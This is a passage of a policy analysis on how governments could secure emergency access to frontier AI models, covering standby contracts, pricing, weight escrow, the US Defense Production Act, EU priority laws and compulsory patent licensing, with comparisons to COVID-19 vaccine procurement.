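GSA issued the final clause at the end of September and made it mandatory for new contracts from 19 October, with formal rulemaking still to come. GSA says it revised the clause to ease the burden on contractors, so the broad licence probably did not return, but an official should read the licence paragraph before relying on either draft. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may suspend its use of a model at any time. The law firm Wiley notes in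 *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause also overrides a company's conflicting terms of service.

Under the final terms, before a contractor retires or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the successor alongside it for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that this does not guarantee an overlap. If the agency buys through an intermediary and the developer retires the model, the intermediary need only pass on the notice within five business days and do its best to provide the successor. These terms are sensible in ordinary times, but an agency that needs a particular model on a particular day would have to negotiate stronger ones.

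### Reserving capacity and fixing the price

A standby contract for a frontier model should first cover computing capacity, and Emergent's failure is a reason to define that capacity by results. The agency should buy a set number of requests answered per minute, by a named model, starting within a set number of hours of a call. The provider should adjust the security filters for defensive work beforehand, so that they don't block analysis of the flaw.

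Standby capacity should be cheaper for AI than for vaccines, because an idle vaccine line earns nothing, while a provider can rent reserved chips to customers who accept possible interruptions. For example, using invented figures, if an agency wants 1,000 chips on call at $3 an hour each, keeping them idle all year would cost about $26m. If interruptible customers cover 60% of that, the agency pays about $10.5m a year. If a serious attack comes once in twenty years, the agency spends about $210m on standby capacity per attack, which is worthwhile if having the model from the first hour prevents more damage than that.

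In the AstraZeneca case, several buyers had claims on the same vaccine output, and the EU learned its place in the queue when the doses didn't arrive. An AI provider could create the same problem by promising the same spare chips to ten governments, on the assumption that they won't all need them at once. That assumption is reasonable if their emergencies are unrelated, but not if they all run the same flawed software. Companies assured the EU that they had no conflicting contracts, but this did not prevent the dispute. AI providers should instead have to disclose to the agency and its auditor how much priority capacity they have promised in total and who comes first.

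The number of chips is fixed during an attack, so giving the agency priority pushes someone else back, possibly the security firm that protects the hospitals. The agency should therefore be able to pass its reserved capacity on to those it displaces. Only money spent well before an emergency can add chips, and this is the part of Castillo and colleagues' argument that applies most directly.

The price clause needs more care than the vaccine contracts suggest, because a dose bought in 2020 did the same job in 2021, while the price of a given level of AI capability has tended to fall fast. An agency that fixes a price for three years may soon be overpaying. One that fixes nothing is open to hold-up. A formula can deal with both:

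payment = standby fee + usage × the lower of (price at signing, provider's current best price) − credits for missed capacity

The agency pays the standby fee whether or not an emergency comes, so it risks paying for capacity it never uses. The credits the provider owes if it fails to deliver serve the same purpose as the EU's discounts for late delivery. They should be large enough to deter the provider from breaking its commitment, since a provider with several desperate customers might otherwise pay the credit and sell the capacity to a higher bidder.

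Current federal deals are very different from this. Under GSA's OneGov programme, which negotiates discounts for the whole government, agencies could get Claude for $1 per user until 31 October 2026, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026). *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the replacement is a 40% discount on metered use with no minimum purchase. OpenAI had already moved from a flat fee to usage-based pricing, according to *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026).

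Offering nearly free access and then charging metered prices is a common way to win customers, and 40% off is still a good deal for routine work. But the discount doesn't cap the price, so if a provider doubled its list price, an agency with a 40% discount would pay 20% more than the old list price. An agency that hasn't committed to a minimum purchase also gives the provider little reason to reserve capacity for it.

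### Freezing a version and getting notice

A hosted model, unlike a vial of vaccine, can change after the buyer has tested it. The contract should therefore name a version and keep its weights, filters and default instructions available, since changing any of these can change the answers. GSA's final clause gives a contractor seven days to report a harmful change after identifying it. In an emergency, the agency might by then have acted on a week of worse answers.

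The comparison with vaccines also fails because a frozen model soon becomes outdated. The agency therefore needs early access to each successor and the right to decide when to switch. It should base that decision on its own tests and keep them up to date. Such tests can easily become outdated. The European Court of Auditors found that in December 2020 and January 2021 the Commission was still asking vaccine companies for their plans to start clinical trials in 2020.

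Notice before withdrawal should last as long as the agency needs to replace the model. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of Claude on 30 November, which was 61 days' notice by Zava's count. ChatGPT took more than six months to go from announcement to launch on the Pentagon's portal. An agency that moves at that pace would need at least 180 days' notice. It would also need a ban on retiring the model for commercial reasons during an emergency, though the provider should still be able to stop unlawful uses. Notice also has to come with a remedy. AstraZeneca warned the Commission nearly four weeks before the quarter began, and the Commission could do little with the warning.

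Testing tools can disappear at the same time as a model. Zava notes that OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to shut down on the same day that Anthropic retired its model. An agency that depends on a provider's tools may lose them just when it needs to compare the old model with its replacement, so it should keep its test cases and the software that runs them.

### A copy of the weights held by a third party

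Business customers have long had a neutral agent store a software supplier's source code and release it to them if the supplier goes bankrupt. A government could arrange the same for model weights. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues for holding weights because a vendor's policy cannot then take the model away. Grogan is referring to openly published models and argues that they have caught up with the best closed ones, but the UK AI Security Institute estimates that they still trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

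By that estimate, if the provider deposits a model once and never updates it, the agency may do as well within about seven months with a free open-weight model. The deposit is worthwhile only if the provider adds each new version soon after release, and only for tasks where a few months' lead matters, such as tracing an intruder through a well-defended network. For scanning code, the agency should probably skip the deposit and install an open model.

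The contract has to define in advance the events that release the copy:

- The provider becomes insolvent, or withdraws the model without a successor that has passed the agency's tests.
- The service stays below the reserved capacity for a set time, say 24 hours, during an emergency.
- Another government orders the provider to stop supplying the agency.

The list of release events should not include a provider's refusal to allow a particular use. Otherwise, the agency could declare an emergency, obtain the weights and retrain the model to do what the provider had refused, possibly with good reason. A declared emergency should not be enough by itself, because declarations can outlast the danger by years. An independent arbitrator whom both sides have chosen beforehand should decide within a day whether a release event has occurred, and write down why. Going to court could take too long, since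 the Brussels court took months to rule on AstraZeneca.

The pandemic offers only indirect support for this clause. The EU could not make AstraZeneca's vaccine elsewhere when doses ran short, and a stored recipe would not have helped much without a plant and people who knew the process. Weights are easier to transfer than a vaccine process because a copy is exact, but the agency must also pay for chips and for engineers who have run such a model before, or reserve both with a cloud company independent of the provider. Emergent also showed that reserved capacity can fail when it is needed, so the holder should load every deposited version, run the agency's tests on it and compare the answers with those of the hosted model.

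The strongest argument against the deposit is the risk of theft. Each extra copy is another target, and a criminal who stole the weights of a model that can break into hardened networks could run it without its safeguards. Encrypting the copy and giving the key to a different organisation would reduce the risk. So would leaving the copy with a cloud company that already stores the weights to host the model, although the agency would then depend on that company for both the hosted model and the backup. A provider will want a high price for the deposit and may refuse. If the agency has a good second supplier, the deposit is the first clause to give up.

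### A second supplier, liability and drills

The EU's best protection against AstraZeneca's shortfall was having other suppliers. It had signed with eight companies whose vaccines used four technologies. AstraZeneca and Janssen had each delivered about a third of their contracted doses by the end of June 2021, and extra deliveries from Pfizer and BioNTech filled the gap. But the EU then placed most of its orders for 2022 and 2023 with Pfizer and BioNTech, because they had proved reliable. Agencies that buy AI are likely to do the same, giving more and more work to the model that performs best until the other supplier still has a contract but does almost no work.

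Switching suppliers is also harder for AI than for vaccines. A nurse can give a different vaccine with little retraining, but an agency's programs and procedures may depend on how one model behaves. The contract should therefore give the second supplier a minimum share of the ordinary work, perhaps a fifth, even when its model is somewhat worse. The agency should run its important agents on both models and check that the two suppliers don't use the same cloud provider.

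Providers will also ask for protection from liability. An agency in a hurry may let a model repair software on a running power network, and someone will have to pay if the repair causes a blackout. For vaccines, the EU had the state pay unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken manufacturing standards. That works less well for AI, because regulators had approved the vaccines after large trials, whereas there is no agreed standard for models that repair power-network software. The contract would have to set one, and the provider could, for instance, lose its protection if it changed the model without notice or hid a known failure.

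The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had no plans for exercises to test its pandemic buying, and recommended that it run them. Drills are cheaper for AI than for vaccines, since a model can spend an afternoon on a simulated attack, while a vaccine plant has to stop production or make something. The agency could run an unannounced drill twice a year, calling up the reserved capacity, moving an important task to the second supplier and starting the deposited copy on its own machines, and time each step. Part of the standby fee could depend on the result.

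A drill can't reproduce an emergency in which every government and bank asks the same provider for capacity at once. The agency could run a more realistic drill with the other holders of priority capacity, which would also show whether the provider had sold the same chips twice.

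## Ordering a company to supply: the Defense Production Act

A government can sometimes order a company to supply it when its contract doesn't cover an emergency or its supplier has promised the same chips to someone else. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of national defence to include homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so the Act would almost certainly cover an attack on hospitals and electricity companies.

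The Act originally had seven parts, called titles, and three remain. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes them.

- Title I lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them ahead of others, and to allocate materials, services and facilities.
- Title III pays for new capacity, through loans, grants and promises to buy, at US, Canadian, British and Australian businesses. Congress provided $10bn for pandemic uses of the Act in 2021, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title III can add supply, but slowly, since a grant signed during an attack won't produce a data centre in time.
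- Title VII lets the government collect information from companies, which the Biden administration used to make AI developers report on their training. It also lets competitors make joint plans with the government, with a defence against antitrust claims. Medical suppliers made such an agreement in August 2020. AI and cloud companies could use one to settle in advance who serves which hospitals and banks in an attack, which they might otherwise be afraid to discuss with each other.

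Presidents have used the Act for purposes unrelated to the Korean War, for which it was passed, including baby formula and clean energy. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the Act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that both parties have used to subsidise favoured industries. This criticism matters for AI because a loose definition of national defence does little to restrain an official who wants to use the Act merely because a company's terms are inconvenient.

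### A rated order from issue to delivery

The Commerce Department runs the priority system for most industrial goods and services, under part 700 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Commerce has authorised several other agencies, including the defence and homeland security departments, to give priority ratings to orders for approved programmes. Other departments handle priority orders for food, energy, health resources, civil transport and water. An agency that protects hospital computers should therefore find out beforehand whether its order would come under Commerce's rules or the health department's.

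Under the rules as of May 2025, reprinted on the trade-regulation website CustomsMobile, a rated order needs a rating, a delivery date, an authorised signature and a statement that the company must comply. "As soon as possible" doesn't count as a delivery date. DX orders take priority over DO orders, which take priority over unrated orders, and orders with the same rating have equal priority. Officials use DX for only a few top military programmes, so a cyber agency should expect a DO rating.

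The company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order, which is too slow for a cyber attack. For emergency preparedness, the agency can set a deadline as short as six hours if the hazard has already struck, or 12 if it is imminent. The order has to state the shorter deadline, and an official using an old template could easily leave it out. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's web page *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders* reproduces an older version of the rule that has no emergency deadlines.

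The company must accept unless it has one of a few excuses. It has to reject an order that it can't fill by the date, but then it must offer the earliest date it can manage, and being busy with unrated customers is no excuse. It may also reject an order in these cases, among others, unless Commerce directs otherwise:

- The buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment.
- It doesn't supply the item or perform the service.
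- It makes the item only for its own use and has sold none for two years.

A developer could use the last excuse to reject an agency's ordinary rated order for a stronger model that it used internally but had never sold, even in an emergency.

After accepting a rated order, the company must rearrange its other work if it can't meet the delivery date any other way, and it must pass the rating on to its own suppliers. *Extension of priority ratings*, the federal rule published in the eCFR, gives the example of a navigation-system maker that needs semiconductors. By the same logic, an AI developer that rents its computers would place a rated order with its cloud company, and the priority would extend to those computers.

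The company can't charge more for a rated order than for comparable unrated ones, or impose different terms. This doesn't cap the price, and the Act doesn't authorize price controls unless Congress separately approves them. The Act therefore affects the price mainly by giving the government a stronger fallback if negotiations fail.

Customers who have to wait can't collect damages for the delay. Under another rule that CustomsMobile reprints, a company isn't liable for anything that results from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The company must keep records of the transaction for at least three years. An auditor could ask for these, but they would document the sale rather than what the model did. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would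 probably take the prison term seriously.

An agency can't use a rated order to get more than it needs, or to get it before it needs it, so it would have to use the allocation power to build up its own reserve of computing capacity.

### Priority and allocation

Priority determines whose orders a company fills first, while allocation lets the government decide how a whole supply is divided and used. eCFR's *Allocation Actions* lists three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that haven't arrived yet, the closest legal equivalent to the standby capacity an agency might buy by contract. A directive requires a company to do or stop doing something, such as pausing a video-generation service to free its chips. An allotment caps how much of a supply can go to one use. Commerce could, for instance, limit the chips used for training new models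 so that more are available for defenders' requests.

Commerce can allocate only if priority orders would fall short or would themselves cause severe and prolonged disruption. It must first write a plan that covers the effect on the civilian market, and it must spread the burden equitably among suppliers. Every allocation order needs a start and an end date. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, Commerce needs the president's approval. It could not do all this in the first six hours of an attack, but it could draft most of a set-aside for AI computing before an emergency, and there seems to be no good reason not to.

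The government has also barely used its allocation power since the Korean War, as James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, has documented (cited in Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). FEMA's limits on mask exports in 2020 were a rare exception.

### What the Act did in the pandemic

On 27 March 2020, President Trump directed the health department, HHS, to use the Act to make General Motors (GM) accept and prioritise ventilator orders. On 8 April, HHS announced a $489.4m contract for 30,000 ventilators, or about $16,300 each. The first 6,132 were due by 1 June and the rest by the end of August. GM had never made ventilators. It built them at an electronics plant in Indiana with Ventec, a small company that already had a working design, and finished roughly on schedule.

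It is hard to say how much of this the Act caused. GM and Ventec had begun working together a week before Trump's order and announced their plans for the plant on the same day. The order probably helped to end the negotiations, and the rating meant that parts suppliers had to serve GM first. But the government didn't get a low price. GM's machines cost more than the $15,000 ones from Philips, whose contract HHS had also given a priority rating. GM also needed Ventec's design, which the Act couldn't have supplied.

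The vaccine manufacturers could use their priority ratings to get filters, plastic bags and other materials ahead of other customers. In February 2021, GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported that officials had given priority ratings to 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies by December 2020. GAO found that the manufacturers faced limited production capacity, disrupted supplies and a shortage of trained workers. A rating helps most with supplies. It can also redirect existing capacity from other users, but it doesn't add trained workers. Emergent's Baltimore plant ruined vaccine even though the government had first claim on its production lines.

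Giving vaccine orders priority delayed supplies for other buyers. In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics said that rated vaccine orders had taken up capacity at Catalent, the contractor that filled its drug Tepezza. Tepezza treats a thyroid disease that can damage eyesight, and patients faced a shortage until the spring. The law protected Catalent from claims for obeying the orders. In a cyber attack, a firm that protects hospitals might similarly lose access to a model because an agency's order takes priority.

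In April 2020, FEMA also used the allocation power to forbid exports of five kinds of masks, respirators and gloves without its approval. The administration asked 3M to stop sending American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. 3M publicly objected that this would have humanitarian consequences and invite retaliation. The two sides agreed that 3M would import 166.5 million respirators over three months and keep exporting.

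A year later, Adar Poonawalla, the head of the Serum Institute of India, publicly asked President Biden to release raw materials for vaccines. The US hadn't formally banned their export, but American suppliers had to fill rated orders first, which had much the same effect. On 3 June 2021, the White House said it would lift the ratings for the AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi vaccines, none of which US regulators had authorised. A foreign ministry that relies on an American AI company's computers could likewise be served last, even if no order mentions it.

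### First place in the queue

The least controversial demand an agency could make of an AI company under the Act is to supply its standard product to the government ahead of other customers. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls this power the Act's workhorse and says the government regularly uses it to buy software and IT services. He was writing the day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026, and he did not think this power was in dispute.

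The company's best reply is that the agency must then take the product as it is, including its usage policy and filters. If the model refuses to analyse a security flaw, priority won't change that. The agency could instead order a version that the company already sells to vetted defenders, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. The company could hardly claim not to supply that item, though it could insist on its usual vetting.

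The agency would often do better to order computing power than a developer's model. Cloud companies already rent out chips, so a rated order would require only a service they normally sell. The agency could then run an open-weight model or its own installed copy without arguing with a developer about permitted uses. For scanning code, which many models do about equally well, this looks like the most dependable way to use the Act for AI.

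Rated orders can also conflict. If the cyber agency, the Pentagon and a power regulator all hold DO orders with one provider, the orders have equal rank. The company then has to serve the earliest delivery date first and, if the dates are the same, the order it received first. These rules work well for aircraft parts but badly for a hosted model, because every agency wants it immediately and for as long as the attack lasts. A directive from Commerce overrides every rating, so Commerce should decide before an attack which agencies come first.

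### The same model without the usage policy

A demand for the existing model without the contract terms that forbid certain uses is more contested. The government argues that the model's weights and capabilities would stay the same and only the terms of sale would change. The Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence, which on a plain reading could include dropping a usage policy.

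A company would answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. Under Commerce's own rules, it may reject a rated order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. It could also cite the rules on allocation, which bar a company from imposing terms that differ from those it had before it received an allocation order. This rule is meant to stop companies from punishing the government with worse terms, but it seems to imply that their ordinary terms continue. The government would reply that the president's power comes from the Act and that Commerce can change its rules or direct otherwise.

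Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the Act applies to AI, as saying that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government. That is a fair reading of the statute, but the regulations and the lack of precedent help the company more than the statute does. The company's position would be much weaker if it had sold the same model without the restriction to anyone else, because the unrestricted version would then be an existing product. A developer that relaxes its terms for one favoured agency therefore risks weakening its own position.

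The company could also rely on the major questions doctrine, under which US courts won't read ambiguous language as giving the executive a power of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government could reply that Congress plainly meant the Act to direct private industry. But a power to decide what private AI may do in war or surveillance is harder to find in the Act than a power to ration aluminium.

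Even a successful order would only compel supply. It wouldn't legalize surveillance or use of force that another law forbids. Whoever reviews the order should therefore ask separately whether the agency could compel the company and whether it could lawfully use the model as it intended.

### A retrained model

The most extreme demand is for the company to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses. To require this, the government has to show that the Act can force a company to make something new. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that it can. The Act's definition of services also includes developing a critical technology item, which could cover retraining.

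The president used the Defense Production Act to order GM to make ventilators, which it had never made before. This is a precedent for giving such an order, but it doesn't settle whether the order was lawful. GM was already planning to make ventilators, and it never asked a court whether the Act could force it to.

Baker has written that if Congress had meant to make companies accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily supply, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The law doesn't clearly state this, and the major questions doctrine makes that omission a bigger problem for the government. Commerce's rules also let a company refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise.

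Rozenshtein compares the demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because the government was asking for authority that Congress had chosen not to give. Those cases arose under the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in court procedure, so the government would have a stronger case under the DPA. Judges might still hesitate to make a company build something that contradicts its own product.

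Retraining also raises a free speech question. If choosing how to train a model is an editorial decision, then forcing a company to remove its model's refusals to help with autonomous weapons would make the company express values it rejects, a kind of compulsion the First Amendment restricts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. The government could answer that it is ordering a tool for its own use and isn't making the company say anything to the public. That answer seems stronger for a model on a classified network than for one that millions of people use, but no court has ruled on either.

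An order to retrain the model would also be hard to enforce, because a prosecutor can prove that a company refused an order much more easily than that its engineers did a grudging job. Removing refusals can also change the model's other behaviour, so the agency would have to test the result while the attack went on. In an emergency, retraining is probably the least useful of these demands as well as the weakest in law. The agency could instead retrain the model itself, but it would have to demand the weights, which are a trade secret.

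### When a threat is enough

The government can benefit from these arguments without winning them. As Rozenshtein points out, Hegseth needed only a threat credible enough to change what the company did, and the legal uncertainty may have been the point. Baker similarly observes that, under the Act in general, having a power that might apply can be enough for the government to get a result by consultation.

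Bullock expects that a company would probably comply under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days. The company's early obedience strengthens the threat, as the bargaining arithmetic shows. In the invented case where access is worth $1,000m, a government with no other fallback gets $450m by staying in the talks, so its threat to issue an order is credible only if the order is worth more than that. If a legal fight holds up supply at a cost of $200m, a successful order leaves the government with $650m, and it needs about a 69% chance of winning in court. If the company obeys first and sues afterwards, there is no delay, a successful order leaves $850m, and a 53% chance is enough. (This assumes that the government gets nothing if it loses, which understates its position. If the attack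 is over before the judge rules, it has already had the model when it needed it.)

The arithmetic covers only disputes about money. A company that refuses a use on principle has to weigh the risk of prosecution and lost contracts against how complying would affect its reputation and staff, and the outcome is much harder to predict.

Threats to use the Act also make oversight harder. A rated order has a signature, a rating and a date, and the company must keep the records. If an official mentions the Act in a meeting and the company complies, there may be no record except the new contract, which will look voluntary. An overseer who counts only formal uses of Title I will miss some of its effect. Congress could require agencies to log each time they raise the Act with a supplier, as well as every order they issue.

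### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the Act's powers end on a fixed date unless Congress renews them, which it had done at least 53 times by early 2026. Renewals used to last five or six years, but recent ones have lasted only months:

| Expiry date | What happened next |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Most powers lapsed until a new law in November |
| 30 January 2026 | Congress extended them in December 2025, in the annual defence law |
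| 30 September 2026 | Congress extended them in a stopgap funding law |
| 11 December 2026 | Current expiry date |

The 2025 lapse lasted about six weeks. It ended when Trump signed a funding law on 12 November (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, 2025). The latest extension is a single amendment (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law containing it passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and the president signed it in early September.

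Government funding was due to run out on the same date, 11 December. On 30 November, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that lawmakers had only a few working days left and were discussing another stopgap, until February or March. If they pass one without a clause extending the Act, most of its powers will lapse even though the government stays open.

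Phillips (2026) reported in September, in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, that Trump was pointing to the Act as a way to rein in threats from AI. Experts cautioned that nobody had tested such laws on frontier models. The expiry date is the more immediate weakness, because an attack could come after the Act lapses and before Congress renews it.

An agency can partly protect itself against a lapse in the Act. The law firm Haynes Boone advised that, during the 2025 lapse, agencies couldn't sign new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones, but could arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already had a rating and allowed for repeat orders. A standby contract for AI should therefore get its rating while the Act is in force. The rating won't give later orders an earlier priority date, because each order under such a contract ranks from the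 day the supplier receives it. The protection for companies that obey and the power to make joint industry plans don't expire, so they still apply during a lapse.

A House bill for a longer renewal, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. The Senate had no companion bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service. An amendment proposed in June and posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) would have attached the bill to the House's annual defence bill.

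H.R. 7688, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would tie Title I to a national emergency or natural disaster declared by the president, or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary. The Congressional Research Service reads this as a possible limit on the power to put government orders first. But the bill puts the condition in the subsection that restricts control of the civilian market, and the government could argue that an ordinary rated order doesn't control that market and so needs no declaration. If Congress wants every Title I order to depend on an emergency, it should say so in the subsection that grants the power.

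The bill's other changes are clearer. The president could justify an order only as necessary for national defence, no longer as "appropriate". Control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market would end after a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. The bill would also raise a $10,000 penalty in the Act to $100,000. Less helpfully for oversight, it would let officials waive the priority rules to speed up purchases of critical technologies, which could well include AI.

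Requiring a national emergency would by itself do little to restrain a president, who can declare one with a signature. Dozens are in force at any time. But the bill also requires the government to use the power to address the emergency it cites, so a court or a congressional committee could ask which emergency an order to an AI company was meant to address. The government would have trouble linking a dispute about contract terms in an ordinary month to any of them. In a real attack, the requirement would place almost no limit on the government.

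### Priority requests in the European Union

European law relies more on consent. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, lets the European Commission send companies priority-rated requests for goods that a crisis has made scarce. The member states must first activate an emergency mode through the Council. A company can decline a request, but if it accepts, the request takes precedence over its other contracts. The law excludes medicines, semiconductors and defence products. Its priority requests concern the production and supply of goods, so they probably would not cover an AI model running on a provider's computers.

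The EU's Chips Act of 2023 is tougher but covers only semiconductors. Once the Council declares a supply crisis, the Commission can require certain chip plants to accept and prioritise orders, at a fair price, for critical sectors such as health and energy. The duty applies mainly to plants that agreed to it in return for public money or that have gained a special status under the Act, which brings benefits such as faster permits. Companies can ask the Commission to reconsider an order that they can't fill or that would burden them unreasonably.

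Neither law would help much on the first day of a cyber attack, because the Commission cannot act under either until the Council makes a decision. By contrast, an American agency can demand an answer within six hours. But the Chips Act ties the duty to supply to a benefit that the company chose to take, and any government could do the same for AI, even without an equivalent of the DPA. A state that offers an AI company subsidies, land or a fast grid connection for a data centre could ask for priority in emergencies in return, and write down at the start what it may and may not demand. Because the company would have agreed to this duty, the government would have far less need to threaten it.

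## Overriding a company's patents and trade secrets

A priority order puts the government ahead of other customers, but the company still makes the product. If it can't make enough, or won't sell on acceptable terms, most governments can let another manufacturer use its patents. During the COVID-19 pandemic, this worked for one or two drugs. It failed for vaccines because a patent covers only what its owner has published, and making a vaccine also takes unpublished knowledge. AI models present a similar problem, since a developer may publish some of its methods but keeps the weights secret.

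### The international rules

The main rules are in TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. Patent applicants must describe their invention clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out. Article 31 sets the conditions under which a state may let someone use the invention without the owner's consent. States can choose their own grounds for doing so, provided they follow the procedure (Boston University Global Development Policy Center, 2025).

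Anyone seeking a compulsory licence must normally first try to negotiate a voluntary one with the owner on reasonable commercial terms. A state can waive this requirement in a national emergency, in other cases of extreme urgency, or when the use is public and non-commercial. In an emergency, it must still notify the owner as soon as reasonably practicable. The owner must receive "adequate remuneration", which takes account of the licence's economic value, and can ask a court or another independent authority to review both the licence and the payment. National law determines whether a minister, a patent office or a court grants the licence.

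Goods made under a licence must also mainly supply the home market, so a licence is little use to a country without factories. A later exception lets countries make medicines under licence for export, but it is cumbersome. In 2021 Bolivia told the WTO that it wanted to import Covid vaccines this way, and a Canadian company, Biolyse, offered to make the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Canada never gave Biolyse permission. The rules are tighter for semiconductor patents, which a state may license only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive conduct. A state could therefore probably have chips made for its own agencies but not for sale to banks.

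### Government use in the United States

American law has a quicker route. Under the U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases*, usually known as section 1498, the government can use a patented invention first and pay afterwards. The section doesn't require an emergency, negotiation or notice. The owner can't stop the use and can only sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". That means the owner has to discover the use and bring the case, and a judge sets the payment.

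The section also protects contractors. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) recounts that the original 1910 law covered only the government's own use. In 1918 the Supreme Court held that a patent owner could sue a shipbuilder that was making destroyers for the Navy, and Congress extended the protection to contractors that July. The protection now covers a contractor that acts "for the Government" and with the government's authorisation or consent.

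A dispute over Moderna's Covid vaccine depends on the meaning of "for the Government" in section 1498. The Army paid Moderna about $8.2bn for just over 500 million doses, under a contract that authorised the company to use any US patent. Arbutus and Genevant, which hold patents on technology for delivering this kind of vaccine, sued Moderna instead of the government. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware (2026) accepted Moderna's section 1498 defence only for the roughly six million doses that went directly to government employees. It held that the other 494 million were for the public, so the section did not cover them.

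Bloomberg's *Moderna Vaccine Patent Deal Sets Up High-Stakes Immunity Appeal* (2026) reports that Moderna agreed in March to pay $950m to settle the patent dispute, and up to $1.3bn more if it loses its immunity appeal. The extra payment would be at most about $2.60 for each of the 494 million doses, for which the Army paid roughly $16.40 each.

The U.S. Department of Justice has sided with Moderna, arguing that the ruling exposes contractors to injunctions and triple damages, which could deter them from government work or lead them to raise their prices. AIPLA (2026), an association of intellectual property lawyers, contends that courts should apply the test themselves and not leave it to the executive. That is a fair worry, since otherwise an agency could strip any patent owner of its right to an injunction by adding a clause to a contract. But the ruling oddly treats vaccine for office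 staff as more governmental than vaccine for a national emergency. Law360's *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'* describes an appeal judge who repeatedly asked why Moderna's work wasn't for the government. The court had not announced a decision by early December 2026.

In a simpler case that February, the same appeals court upheld the immunity of AeroVironment, which had developed a Mars helicopter for NASA, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens (2026). NASA was clearly both the customer and the user. A cyber agency that uses a patented AI method on its own networks would be in a similar position. If it hires a contractor to repair the software of private hospitals, the hospitals are the recipients, and under the Delaware ruling a patent owner could sue the contractor. A standby contract should therefore authorise the use of patents and promise to cover the contractor's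 patent costs. The government may have to pay in any case. Arbutus and Genevant filed a claim against the United States in March 2026.

### What the pandemic licences achieved

| Government | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, March 2020 | Authorised imports of generic lopinavir/ritonavir, an HIV drug sold by AbbVie | AbbVie stopped enforcing its patents on the drug worldwide. Trials then found that it didn't help Covid patients |
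| Canada, March 2020 | Gave itself power to use any patented invention needed for the emergency, without negotiating first | The power to issue new authorisations lapsed that September, unused |
| Germany, March 2020 | Let the health ministry order the use of patents on medical products | The ministry issued no such order |
| Hungary, 2020 | Licensed the drug maker Gedeon Richter to produce remdesivir, an antiviral owned by Gilead | Richter made it for Hungarian patients |
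| Russia, December 2020 | Let the drug maker Pharmasyntez produce remdesivir for a year | Pharmasyntez supplied it. The Supreme Court rejected Gilead's challenge in 2021 |
| WTO members, June 2022 | Agreed that developing countries could license Covid vaccine patents more easily, including for export | No country is known to have used the decision |

Supporters of these powers say that the threat matters more than the licence. The Engelberg Center at New York University says in a guide to section 1498 that the prospect of government use can be leverage in a negotiation. The usual American example is from 2001, when the health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro after someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and politicians. Bayer cut its price to the government from about $1.80 a tablet to 95 cents. AbbVie retreated even faster in 2020.

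Neither concession is strong evidence that threats work. The government was ordering 100 million tablets of Cipro and could have expected a discount anyway. AbbVie gave up exclusivity on a drug that was two decades old and turned out not to work against Covid. It's also hard to name a concession that the Canadian or German law produced. Threats carry risks too, since early users of compulsory licences met strong opposition from industry and rich countries, according to the Boston University Global Development Policy Center.

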